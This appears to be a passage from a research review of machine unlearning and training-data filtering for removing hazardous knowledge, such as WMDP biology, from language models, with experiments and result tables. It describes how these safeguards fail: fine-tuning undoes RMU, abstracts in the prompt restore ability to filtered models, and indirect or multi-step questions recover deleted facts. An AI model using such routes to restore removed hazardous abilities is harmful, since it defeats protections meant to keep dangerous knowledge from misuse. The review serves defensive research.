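But the user in this example has to know what a tiger is, so some of the ability comes from the user. The definition also doesn't restore everything the model has lost. A tiger's size and stripes don't imply that tigers swim well or live in Sumatra, so perfect deletion would remove those facts. The argument is therefore strongest for things that follow from common knowledge and weakest for isolated facts. Shumailov and colleagues report no experiment measuring how much a description restores, though other researchers have since tried supplying missing material to models trained on filtered data.

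Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, studied knowledge-graph embeddings, a simpler kind of model that stores a list of numbers for each entity and relation and uses them to rank possible facts by plausibility. They retrained such a model without certain facts, then continued training it on other true facts. The model partly recovered the missing facts, because facts in the graph predict one another. They also cite an earlier result in which a language model retrained without facts about invented authors regained none of them during harmless further training. That makes sense, because details such as an invented author's father's occupation can't be inferred from anything else the model has learned.

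Fazel and colleagues say a model has failed to forget only if it recovers more of the deleted facts than a model retrained without them. This standard is reasonable when someone asks a company to delete their data, because the company can't be blamed for what can be worked out from data it may keep. It is a poor standard for a hazardous ability, which is dangerous regardless of how the model acquired it.

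### Deductive closure

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, found a way to measure whether a deleted fact still follows from the rest. They write each fact as a triple, such as (Camila, child, Wyatt), which means that Camila's child is Wyatt. Rules state which facts imply others:

(X, husband, Z) and (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

In words, if X's husband is Y's father, then Y is X's child.

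The deductive closure of a set of facts K under a set of rules R, written Ω(K, R), contains every fact in K and every fact that anyone can reach by applying the rules repeatedly. Suppose a method removes a set of facts U in order to delete a target fact k. The method has deeply unlearned k if

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

where K \ U is what remains. If the method has removed k but the remaining facts still imply it, the unlearning is superficial.

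A family of three is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a model knows four facts:

- T: (Camila, child, Wyatt), the target
- A: (Wyatt, father, Xavier)
- B: (Camila, husband, Xavier)
- C: (Xavier, wife, Camila)

Suppose a second rule turns "Xavier's wife is Camila" into "Camila's husband is Xavier". Deleting T alone fails because A and B together imply it. Deleting T and B also fails because C restores B, and A and B then restore T. Deleting T and A works because the remaining facts don't identify Wyatt's father. Deleting T, B and C also works.

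The sets {T, A} and {T, B, C} are both minimal deletion sets, which means that each is enough to block the target but would stop being enough if the developer kept any one of its facts. Wu and colleagues use these sets to define two scores:

recall = the largest share of any minimal deletion set that the method removed

accuracy = the share of facts outside that minimal set that the method kept

A method that removes T and B has removed half of {T, A} and two-thirds of {T, B, C}, so its recall is 0.67. Its accuracy is 1 because it kept A, the only fact outside {T, B, C}. Despite these respectable scores, anyone can still derive the target, because only a recall of 1 blocks every derivation.

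Finding the minimal set that best matches what a method removed can take impractically long in a large family, so Wu and colleagues generated many minimal sets at random and used the best match. For more than half of the facts in their dataset, they found between 6 and 17 minimal sets. Deleting one fact so that it couldn't be worked out again could require deleting more than ten facts.

### Deleting one family relationship

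For their experiment, Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, such as birth years and jobs. They wrote 48 rules about families and trained four language models on the facts. They then tried to delete 55 family relationships, one at a time, with four methods:

- Gradient ascent trains the model to make the target less likely.
- Negative preference optimization (NPO) does the same but limits how far the model moves from the original.
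- The task vector method trains a copy to memorise the target, then shifts the original's weights in the opposite direction.
- Who's Harry Potter also trains a copy to memorise the target, but uses it to lower the probability of the words that the copy favours.

Each method has a setting that controls how aggressive it is. The table gives each method's accuracy once it was aggressive enough to reach a recall of at least 0.8.

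| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

Every method lost more than 20% of the facts it should have kept when deleting a single relationship. Even a recall of 0.8 may not stop someone from deriving that relationship. When the researchers instead required an accuracy of at least 0.8, the best average recall was 0.75, so someone could often still derive the relationship. Deleting only the relationship itself was much easier, and gradient ascent could do it with little loss.

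The damage was worst for knowledge closely related to the target. At a recall of at least 0.8, gradient ascent kept more than 80% of the biographical facts in the two Llama models but only about 60% of the family relationships. This fits the view that abilities depend on shared parts, though better methods might do less damage. The three stronger methods generally did better on the two larger models, and all four models are small by current standards.

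Wu and colleagues applied the rules themselves to the facts each model still gave, and did not ask the models to derive anything. Their results show what a person could work out by questioning a model, not necessarily what the model would work out alone. This matters because Balesni, Korbak and Evans found that models trained on separate invented facts usually couldn't combine them without writing out the steps. A model might fail when asked directly for Camila's child but succeed when it first writes down who her husband is. An evaluator who allowed only short answers would therefore overestimate how well the deletion had worked.

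### Asking indirect questions

Other researchers have asked the unlearned model itself indirect questions. In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) deleted real facts from Llama 3 8B, then tested it with direct questions, paraphrases, reversed questions and questions that take two or three steps. To check whether the model has forgotten that Einstein won a Nobel Prize, they might ask which physicist who developed relativity won one. On a scale where 1 means complete forgetting, the unlearning method NPO scored 0.635 on direct questions, but only 0.406 on multi-step questions and 0.209 on reversed ones.

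Their own method did much better. It suppresses the target fact while holding ten related facts steady. Trained only on direct questions, it scored 1.000 on both direct and multi-step ones, while the score for retained knowledge fell only slightly, from 0.728 to 0.698. Forgetting can therefore spread from direct questions to indirect ones with little loss of other knowledge, at least for simple facts. Reversed questions remained harder, with a score of 0.725.

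The measured effect of unlearning depends heavily on the form of the question. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six unlearning methods on three models, using direct questions and six forms of reasoning, such as following a chain of facts, eliminating alternatives, and reasoning backwards from a false consequence. It measured the percentage of the original accuracy that each method removed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the task vector method removed 63.5% on chain questions but only 27.6% on backward questions, while gradient ascent removed 88.6% on backward questions and 33.3% on elimination questions. In Qwen3-14B, a newer method called PALU removed 80.4% on direct questions but nothing on backward ones, where accuracy rose slightly. No form of reasoning was the hardest to block for every method, so an evaluator can't rely on one kind of indirect question.

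A correct answer to an indirect question doesn't always mean that the model has derived the deleted fact. Qian and colleagues mention a model that can't give Tom Cruise's nationality but can name the continent of his country. The model may still store his nationality and use it as an unstated step, in which case the deletion only stopped it from answering one form of the question. Or it may infer the continent from his birthplace. Only the second explanation supports the view that models rebuild abilities from shared parts, because a fact that is still stored could have a dedicated representation.

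### Inferences that are only probable

Most real facts can't be derived from other facts by exact rules. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give the example of a model that has lost the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that Mount Fuji has a summit crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. These remaining facts make it likely, but not certain, that Mount Fuji is a volcano, since meteorites form craters too. A test with fixed rules must either accept such an inference as proof or ignore it.

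Wei and colleagues instead measured how strongly the remaining facts supported the target. They chose 200 real facts that each of two models knew, applied several unlearning methods, and questioned the model about related facts. They kept the facts that the model still held with enough confidence and that lay on a path of up to three steps from one end of the target fact to the other. A second language model, acting as judge, then rated how well these facts supported the target, from 0 (no support) to 5 (near certainty). If f is that rating, the forgetting score is the average of

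(f before unlearning − f after unlearning) / f before unlearning

In most cases, this score was at least 20% lower than the score based on the target fact alone. For example, one method applied to Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.715 on the target alone and 0.516 when the judge also saw related facts. The judge's ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students on a sample of 50 targets. However, people sometimes missed inferences when there were many facts, and the judge sometimes missed inferences with several steps.

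One of their cases shows how loose these inferences can be. After unlearning, a model no longer assigned high confidence to the statement that the firm B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto. It still assigned fairly high confidence to the statements that the firm was known for its connection with Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place. The judge could infer the deleted fact from these two. This is a good guess but not a certain one, because an owner can buy a building that somebody else designed. The score therefore measures how much the remaining facts would help a capable guesser. That may be what matters to someone worried about misuse, but it is weaker than showing that the model retains the fact.

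### Cutting as few supporting facts as possible

If related facts can restore a deleted one, developers could delete those facts too. In September 2026, Wang, Niu and colleagues tested this approach in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* on much larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base, with facts from the Harry Potter novels. For example, after the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings is deleted, a model may still contain the fact that they have the same parents.

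Their method first searches for paths of related facts by questioning the model. The Jacobian lens, which can find names the model is processing but doesn't mention, supplies extra candidates. Another language model then discards paths that don't support the target. Finally, the method finds a minimum cut, which is the set of facts with the lowest total weight that includes at least one from every remaining path. Each fact's weight is the model's confidence in it, so the method tends to delete facts in which the model has less confidence.

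Suppose the model is 95% confident that Arthur is Ron's father, 80% confident that he is Ginny's father, 90% confident that Molly is Ron's mother, and 75% confident that she is Ginny's mother. The model can infer that Ron and Ginny are siblings through either parent. Deleting both facts about Ginny's parents blocks both inferences while removing the least total confidence, 0.80 + 0.75 = 1.55, and keeps both facts about Ron's parents. Deleting all four facts would remove 3.40.

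Wang and colleagues compared three choices of what to delete for 100 target facts. The results below use NPO combined with training on text the model should retain. "Nearby" is the share of neighbouring facts on which the model gave the same answer as before.

| Facts deleted | Gemma: forgetting | Gemma: nearby | Qwen: forgetting | Qwen: nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.555 | 0.948 |
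| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.947 | 0.613 |
| Targets and the minimum cut | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.883 | 0.891 |

On Gemma, deleting all the supporting facts nearly maximised the forgetting score but ruined the model's knowledge of the surrounding story. Deleting only the minimum cut avoided most of that damage but also lost most of the gain in forgetting. The tradeoff was much better on Qwen. How much damage it does to remove a derivable fact therefore depends on the model as well as on the facts.

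The "nearby" score also leaves out some of the damage, because it excludes every fact in the supporting paths. In the Weasley example, the model would lose the facts about who Ginny's parents are, but this wouldn't lower the score. Those facts are harmless in themselves, and a reader of the novels would want them kept.

### What the forgetting score measures

The forgetting score measures how much a method weakened the supporting paths. Wang and colleagues measure a path's strength by the model's confidence in its weakest fact. If that confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the path scores (0.8 − 0.6) / 0.8, or 0.25. If the model incorrectly answers a question about any fact on the path, the path scores 1. The final score averages over the paths for each target, and then over targets. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the model could still derive the target.

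Because the forgetting score is an average over supporting paths, it can be high even when the model can still derive the fact. If a fact has four supporting paths and the method breaks three but leaves the fourth unchanged, the fact scores 0.75, although the fourth path may still be enough to derive it. A high score also doesn't show that the forgetting was selective, because a model that answers everything incorrectly scores 1. When the researchers used plain gradient ascent to delete all supporting facts from Gemma, the forgetting score was 1.000, but scores for nearby knowledge and general reasoning both fell to zero.

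Some of the benefit of the minimum cut came from additional training. On Qwen, the cut increased the number of examples from 100 to 236. When the researchers also gave the targets-only version 236 examples, its forgetting score rose from 0.555 to 0.716, compared with 0.883 for the cut. Choosing the right supporting facts therefore accounts for about half of the improvement with this method. With equal numbers of examples, the cut still scored 0.033 to 0.167 higher across all five training methods.

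The methods also deleted facts less effectively as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, the average score across the five methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. One method's score fell from 0.996 to 0.485. Wang and colleagues suggest that their search may have found a smaller share of the supporting paths for the added targets. They had ranked targets by number of known paths, so the added targets also differed in that respect, and the larger number of targets may not be the only cause of the decline. A developer trying to remove a whole hazardous subject would have to delete far more than 200 facts.

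A minimum cut also blocks only the paths that somebody has found. On Gemma, the search found 1,376 usable paths for the 100 targets, while a search of a reference graph built from the novels found 2,794. Researchers can make this comparison for fiction because they have the complete text, but they have no such text for everything a model learned in training.

### When connections help and when they hurt

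These results might suggest that well-connected knowledge is always harder to remove. Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, found that it depends on the method. They measured entanglement, meaning how closely a fact is connected with the rest of what a model knows, using prompts about Harry Potter and about US senators from 2000 to 2010. For each subject, they built a network that links people and things mentioned together in the source texts, and picked a few prominent ones as anchors. A prompt's entanglement score is

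score = Σ (number of mentions of n) × 0.85^(links from n to the nearest anchor)

added up over every entity n named in the prompt. A prompt that mentions Harry, an anchor, and a minor character two links away scores 1 + 0.85², or about 1.72.

Before unlearning, models answered highly entangled prompts correctly more often, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. The researchers then tried two unlearning methods on four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. Who's Harry Potter, which in this version retrains the model to give generic continuations, weakened the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.33. Gradient ascent, combined with a penalty for changing other answers, reversed it to between −0.14 and −0.25 in every combination of subject and model, so more entangled facts were less likely to survive.

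Shah and colleagues explain the reversal by shared parameters. A highly connected fact depends on parameters that many other targets also use, so gradient ascent damages those parameters repeatedly. Generic continuations change what the model writes but may leave its internal connections mostly intact. On this account, shared parameters can make a fact easier to remove with gradient ascent but harder to remove with generic continuations.

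They also rewrote prompts to name more or fewer entities while asking the same question. Raising a prompt's score increased correct answers from 11% to 69% after Who's Harry Potter but reduced them from 13% to 4% after gradient ascent. Lowering the score had the opposite effects. This is better evidence than the correlations, but it doesn't settle the explanation. Naming an extra character gives the model a hint that could help it recall a fact, but also makes the prompt look more like the text that gradient ascent trained the model to handle badly. Both effects could occur even if the underlying facts were stored in the same way.

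The correlations after unlearning are also fairly weak. A correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in whether the model answers correctly. Entanglement could help an evaluator decide which facts to test first, but it can't show that a particular fact is gone from the model.

### From family trees to practical abilities

Family relationships are convenient for these experiments because a rule either applies or it doesn't, and its conclusion is as certain as the facts it uses. But the rule about Camila's husband would give the wrong answer for a stepchild. Wu and colleagues call for a framework that can handle more complicated facts and reasoning. Dahal and colleagues excluded relations such as "used for" from their main multi-step results because such questions often have several right answers.

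Practical abilities require skill and judgement as well as facts. Someone learning to make violins can know that the front is spruce, that the maker carves it to a few millimetres thick, and that its stiffness affects the sound, and still not know when to stop carving a particular piece of wood. They can't deduce this from facts about violins, so a model could keep every such fact and still be unable to guide someone through the work. Experiments on derivable facts therefore probably overstate how easily a model could rebuild a long procedure.

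The chance of error also grows with each step. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the task without a mistake only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). But if someone notices each mistake and lets the model retry that step once, with the same chance of success, the figure rises to about 95%. Whether a model can rebuild an ability from its parts may therefore depend as much on feedback as on its knowledge.

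Deductive closure can also make an ability look harder to rebuild than it is. A violin maker who has lost the recipe for one varnish can use another, or experiment until something works. Under a test with fixed rules, the recipe would count as successfully deleted, even though the maker could still finish the violin. A minimum cut has the same weakness, because nobody can list every substitute in advance.

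## Experiments that control what the model learns in training

Most language models learn from more text than anyone could read, so when one answers a hazardous question, researchers usually can't tell whether it recalled the answer or worked it out. They can remove this uncertainty by controlling the training. Some leave out every document on a subject, some include only scattered hints about a hidden fact, and some make the network store one subject in a part they can delete.

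### Leaving out the documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing text related to the biology part of WMDP. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subject. They kept any training document with fewer than two of these terms, which was more than 90% of documents. A small classifier could then filter the rest by content. For the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the main training text and 9% of the selected text used in the last stage.

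The model trained on unfiltered text scored about 50% on the WMDP biology questions, only slightly above the 46% scored by always picking the longest answer. The researchers therefore used two harder versions of the test. One leaves out questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other hides the options and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answers. With the options hidden, the filtered models scored at chance. With the options visible, they scored between the unfiltered model and models treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that, like RMU, scrambles the activations on unwanted text. The researchers saw no drop in performance on unrelated subjects.

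The effects of filtering also lasted much longer than those of unlearning. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't raise the filtered models' scores. The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens about the filtered-out subject, whereas earlier safeguards generally failed within several hundred steps.

O'Brien and colleagues then supplied the missing information in the prompt. They had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, each meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. Given the abstracts, the filtered models and the unfiltered model all did well. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no model resisted retraining combined with the abstracts.

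### Leaving out single words

A document that passes a filter can still contain a passage on the unwanted subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) note that GPT-2 learned basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject.

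To find the medical tokens, they selected 600 features with medical descriptions from an SAE trained on a Gemma model. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. They required two because some features were too broad and the descriptions varied in quality. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to filter the full training text. This is a good use for a feature catalogue, but the features only have to identify a subject, not an ability.

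After token filtering, the largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were filtered instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and slightly lower than the unfiltered model on biology, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Its written answers on medicine were often fluent nonsense, such as one that described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

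Filtering hurt larger models more, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened steadily from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. If general reasoning could easily replace the missing text, the gap should have narrowed. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend on the removed subjects in models of up to 5 billion parameters, while the gap on other subjects stayed small. All these models are small by current standards, though, and Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses, or from a few examples in its prompt.

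In a side experiment, Rathi and Radford trained a linear probe to tell medical tokens from other tokens using a filtered model's activations. The probe did almost as well as one on an unfiltered model, and the difference shrank as the models grew. A direction that marks medical text can therefore exist in a model that knows almost no medicine, and an auditor who found that direction and reported a medical ability would be wrong. Rathi and Radford suspect that the probe mainly detects unfamiliar text, because probes on the filtered models struggled to separate neurology from infectious disease.

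### What the missing documents contributed

Filtering experiments support the view that specific knowledge matters. The filtered models had the same design and amount of training as the unfiltered ones and did as well on unrelated subjects, but they couldn't answer questions about the filtered subject. Their general reasoning did not enable them to reconstruct the missing facts from the remaining 90% of the text.

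The experiment with abstracts supports the argument Shumailov and colleagues made with their tiger example, that a model given the missing information can use it through general reasoning. Nobody trained the filtered models to use hazardous information, yet they could do so as soon as it appeared in the prompt. An auditor who examined such a model without the abstract in its prompt could correctly find no trace of the subject and still misjudge what the model could do with a search engine.

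Neither result provides much evidence about long tasks. The researchers wanted the questions to be trivial to answer with the abstract, so success required little more than reading comprehension.

The benchmark is also biased towards showing that specific knowledge matters, because most of its questions test facts, and many facts can't be worked out. If a filter removed every page about cooking at high altitude, the model could still adapt a fudge recipe for Denver, but it could not work out who won last year's fudge competition. Filtering would therefore greatly lower scores on a test of facts like the winner's name, but would hardly change them on a test of problems like adapting the recipe.

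The breadth of the filter matters for the same reason. By removing every document with two of the listed terms, O'Brien and colleagues probably removed much of the knowledge needed to work out hazardous answers, as well as the answers themselves. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) had argued in *Gradient Routing* that a narrow filter might leave enough general biology for a model to work out the hazardous part, while a broad one could make the model useless at biology. The results so far are more encouraging than they predicted, at least for factual questions and small models.

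Another experiment shows that these scores don't measure knowledge alone. O'Brien and colleagues added documents with false information on the unwanted subject, expecting to lower the scores further, but the scores often rose. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology, even when false, made the models better at guessing from the wording of the answer options.

Filtering also doesn't settle whether a hazardous ability needs a dedicated representation. A model that wasn't trained on a subject lacks any feature specific to it, and may lack some of the parts from which it could assemble an answer, so its failure is expected under both views. Filtering does provide evidence that the ability is absent without requiring a search of the network, because the developer knows what the model was trained on.

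### Learning a fact from scattered hints

A filter can only remove text that somebody recognises as relevant. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could learn a fact that no training document states. In one of their five tasks, they hid the identity of a city.

Researchers gave Paris the name "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5 on statements about its distance and direction from other cities. One such statement puts it 16,900 km from Sydney, which narrows it down to a circle on the globe. The distance from another city gives a second circle, which usually crosses the first at two points, and a third distance is enough to tell which point is the city. A few statements together therefore identify the city, though no single one does. The researchers used only reference cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the model couldn't guess from a close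 neighbour, and added noise to the distances so that they wouldn't exactly match any the model had memorised.

They hid five cities in this way and trained on 5,045 statements about each, repeating the experiment with ten copies of the model. On new questions about distant cities, the models' estimates were off by an average of 283 km. The researchers then asked what City 50337 was, which country it was in and what people ate there, although training had included no questions of this kind. The models consistently gave the right answers more often than they gave those same answers when asked about a different code name.

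The models did not succeed reliably. They did worse on distances under 2,000 km, probably because they had seen no short distances in training. In another task, the researchers trained models on the inputs and outputs of 19 hidden functions. A model might see that 19 gives 6, for example, and later have to state that the function divides by three and rounds down. The models could define some of the functions but failed to learn others. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. The researchers also repeated one task with Llama 3, which had to work out hidden ones and zeros from whether their sums were odd or even.

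GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities when the researchers put up to 200 of the hints in the prompt, instead of training on them, and didn't let it write out its reasoning. The models trained on the hints therefore probably worked out the answer during training, rather than recalling thousands of distances and solving the puzzle when asked.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans got a different result. Their models, trained on separate facts about fictional couples, couldn't combine the facts without writing out the steps. The difference may come from how training rewards combining information. Linking City 50337 to Paris improves the model's predictions on about 5,000 examples. No training example about a fictional couple requires both facts, so linking a person to their spouse's birthplace doesn't improve any predictions in training.

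The experiment shows that a model can learn a fact that its training documents don't contain. But if training links the code name to what the model already knows about Paris, the finished model may well contain a readable representation of the answer. An auditor who knew which name to ask about might find "Paris" in the activations. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against relying on filtering the training data than against inspecting the network's internals.

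It also made the inference easy in ways that ordinary text does not. The hints all had the same form, thousands of them concerned one city, and the answer was a place the model already knew well. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* presumably also saw scattered hints about the missing subject, but they still scored at chance when the options were hidden.

### Building a separate place for a subject

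Developers can also let a model learn a subject but control where it stores what it learns. In training, each example produces a gradient, a list of how much each parameter should change to reduce the error on that example. Normally every parameter changes. In a method they call gradient routing, Cloud and colleagues multiply parts of the gradient by zero, so that chosen examples change only chosen parts of the network.

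The simplest experiment by Cloud and colleagues uses handwritten digits. A small network compresses each image into 32 numbers and then redraws it. They note that when such a network trains only on the digits 0 to 4, it can also redraw 5 to 9 with little error, presumably because all digits consist of similar strokes. The ability to redraw 5 to 9 therefore survives even perfect filtering of those digits from the training data.

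They then trained on all ten digits but let 0 to 4 shape only the top 16 numbers and 5 to 9 only the bottom 16, with a penalty that discouraged unnecessary activity. A new decoder given only the bottom half could redraw 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The training method had created a separation that ordinary training on these digits does not require.

The same method can build a dedicated feature in a language model. Cloud and colleagues reserved one dimension of the activations for the word "California" in a model with 303 million parameters. After training, that dimension was also closely aligned with "Sacramento", "Oregon" and "Texas", although they had routed only "California". Raising the activation along that dimension made the model write about California. An auditor of this model would know where to look because its builders chose the dimension.

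Separation was less clean when the researchers routed 20 common biology words to a small part of a 700-million-parameter model. Deleting that part increased the prediction error by 1.69 on text related to WMDP's biology questions and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the part had evidently been important for predicting general text as well. Brief retraining on web text reversed most of the general increase. After the researchers then retrained the model on two of the WMDP-related texts, the error on such text was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.03 for web text.

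### What happens to unlabelled text

A filter lets unlabelled hazardous text into the whole network. Routing can limit the damage. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking, which reserves a few parameters in each layer and treats text according to its label:

- For text labelled as the unwanted subject, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the reserved parameters change.
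- For text labelled as harmless, the reserved parameters are zero, so the rest of the network learns to manage without them.
- For unlabelled text, training proceeds as normal.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero for good.

The researchers tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They deliberately left some Spanish text unlabelled and measured how much of it reached the rest of the network:

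leakage = (Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to do equally well) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in training)

In one run, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage, the ratio of the second number to the first, was therefore about 0.7%. With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition. In the largest model, which had 64 million parameters, leakage was at most 2% even when 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. Smaller models leaked more.

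Cloud and colleagues attribute this to what they call absorption. Labelled text first builds useful features in the reserved part of the network. Those features then help to predict similar unlabelled text, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to correct, so the rest tends to learn less about the subject. Shilov and colleagues found direct signs of this: even with all the masks off, Spanish text mainly changed the reserved parameters.

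They also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Retraining it to predict biology as well as an ordinary model took 350 steps, as many as after a strict filter that also excluded medicine, chemistry and environmental articles, and seven times as many as after RMU. The method needed about 5% to 6% more computing power to reach the same performance on general text. These figures are based on how well the models predict text, because models this small are too weak for WMDP to be informative.

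Roland and colleagues have since added removable modules to models of up to 5 billion parameters. Deleting a module had nearly the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data. One training run could also produce five versions of a model with different subjects removed, whereas filtering would take five runs.

### Moving knowledge out of a trained model

Gradient masking requires training from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, try to create a separate place in a model that has already learned the unwanted subject. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. In two of the three models they studied, each layer has 256 experts and the router picks eight. The method has five steps:

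1. Find the experts to copy. For each expert, the researchers subtract how often the router picks it on general text from how often the router picks it on unwanted text. They copy the eight with the largest difference in each layer and weaken the originals.
2. Separate the training. Unwanted text changes only the new experts. General text changes only the original ones and runs without the new ones.
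3. Train the router. One penalty applies when too little of the unwanted text, or too much general text, goes to the new experts. Another keeps the new experts from being among the eight chosen for general text.
4. Delete the new experts.
5. Apply RMU briefly to what remains.

The developer can also keep the new experts and put them back for trusted users. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing scores 25%. "Fine-tuning" means further training on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, from which the researchers had removed life-science content.

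| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| RMU only | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| RMU only, then fine-tuning | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |
| New experts deleted, RMU, then fine-tuning | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| As above, but with the new experts restored during fine-tuning and deleted afterwards | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

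Deleting the new experts and applying RMU lowered MMLU from 82.4% to 77.2% in Qwen3.5, from 85.0% to 81.0% in Intern-S2, and from 74.3% to 68.7% in Gemma 4.

REX does create a distinct location for hazardous knowledge in the model. In Intern-S2, deleting the new experts lowered the WMDP score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it at about 78.9%. MMLU scores were nearly the same in both cases. This difference is much clearer than the one Seo and Kim found between selected and random directions in LLaDA.

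But most of the knowledge was elsewhere. Even after training designed to concentrate the subject in the new experts, deletion alone removed only 16% to 35% of the original models' above-chance score. Jin and colleagues explain that some knowledge stays in the original experts and some in shared parts, such as attention, that this training doesn't change.

They offer another result as evidence that the new experts store the knowledge. Putting the experts back into the Qwen3.5 model after RMU raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%. This increase probably overstates how much the experts hold, because the same model without them had scored 62.9% before RMU. The restored experts may partly bypass the components that RMU had scrambled, making knowledge in the rest of the network usable again.

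The fine-tuning results fit this explanation. Fine-tuning the released version raised the score from 32.4% to 63.0% in Qwen3.5 and from 29.6% to 64.6% in Intern-S2, almost exactly the levels before RMU. Fine-tuning undid the scrambling but didn't bring back what the researchers had deleted. In Gemma 4, the score recovered less.

The lowest scores after fine-tuning depend on the developer restoring the new experts before fine-tuning begins. The router then sends related text to those experts, so deleting them again removes most of what the model learned from that text. This works without labels, much like absorption. It doesn't protect a model after release, because a user who downloads it doesn't have the deleted experts. The relevant row for that user is the one in which Qwen3.5 returns to 63.0%.

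### Built places and ordinary training

The deleted experts also held harmless knowledge. MMLU's ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of its questions but account for 57% to 75% of the accuracy lost after REX. In Intern-S2, accuracy on these subjects was 68.2% after REX and 85.8% after RMU alone, while accuracy on all other subjects differed by one point. The new experts therefore stored broad knowledge of biology and health, rather than a hazardous ability with its own distinct parts.

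Which abilities end up in the separate place depends on what the developers label. *Safin-1.5* (2026), a report by the Safin Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, where Jin and colleagues also work, describes a model with a single set of removable experts for both biology and cybersecurity. After fine-tuning with the experts in place, deleting them lowered the biology score from 82.8% to 40.8% and the cybersecurity score from 57.4% to 32.5%. The MMLU score fell from 82.6% to 80.2%. Biology and cybersecurity share a location because the developers put them there, so the shared location is not evidence that they are one ability.

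REX also gives some evidence of how ordinary training had arranged the knowledge. Before the separating training began, the eight copied experts per layer already received between 17% and 27% of the router's weight on the unwanted biology text, whereas an equal share would have been 3% to 6%. Ordinary training had therefore produced some specialisation, but the experts most associated with this text also contributed to the model's general abilities. Jin and colleagues only weakened the experts from which they had made the copies, because switching them off would have severely damaged those abilities.

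A built module gives an auditor something definite to check. Cloud and colleagues suggest that developers could watch for strong activity in a reserved part to detect when a model is using the ability stored there. An auditor could also confirm that a released model no longer contains the part, but that would not show that the model had lost the ability. Without any of its new experts, Gemma 4 still answered 70.2% of the biology questions correctly until the researchers applied RMU.

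## Tests of whether unlearning has worked

An unlearned model that fails questions about the targeted subject may have lost the knowledge, may still have it in a form that is harder to reach, or may be too damaged to answer much of anything. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), retraining a large model without the unwanted data costs too much to serve as a comparison, so evaluators rely on proxies that don't verify the removal of internal representations.

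Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If Y is the correct answer, θ is the model's weights after training, and U is the unlearning process, then U has removed the answer when

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

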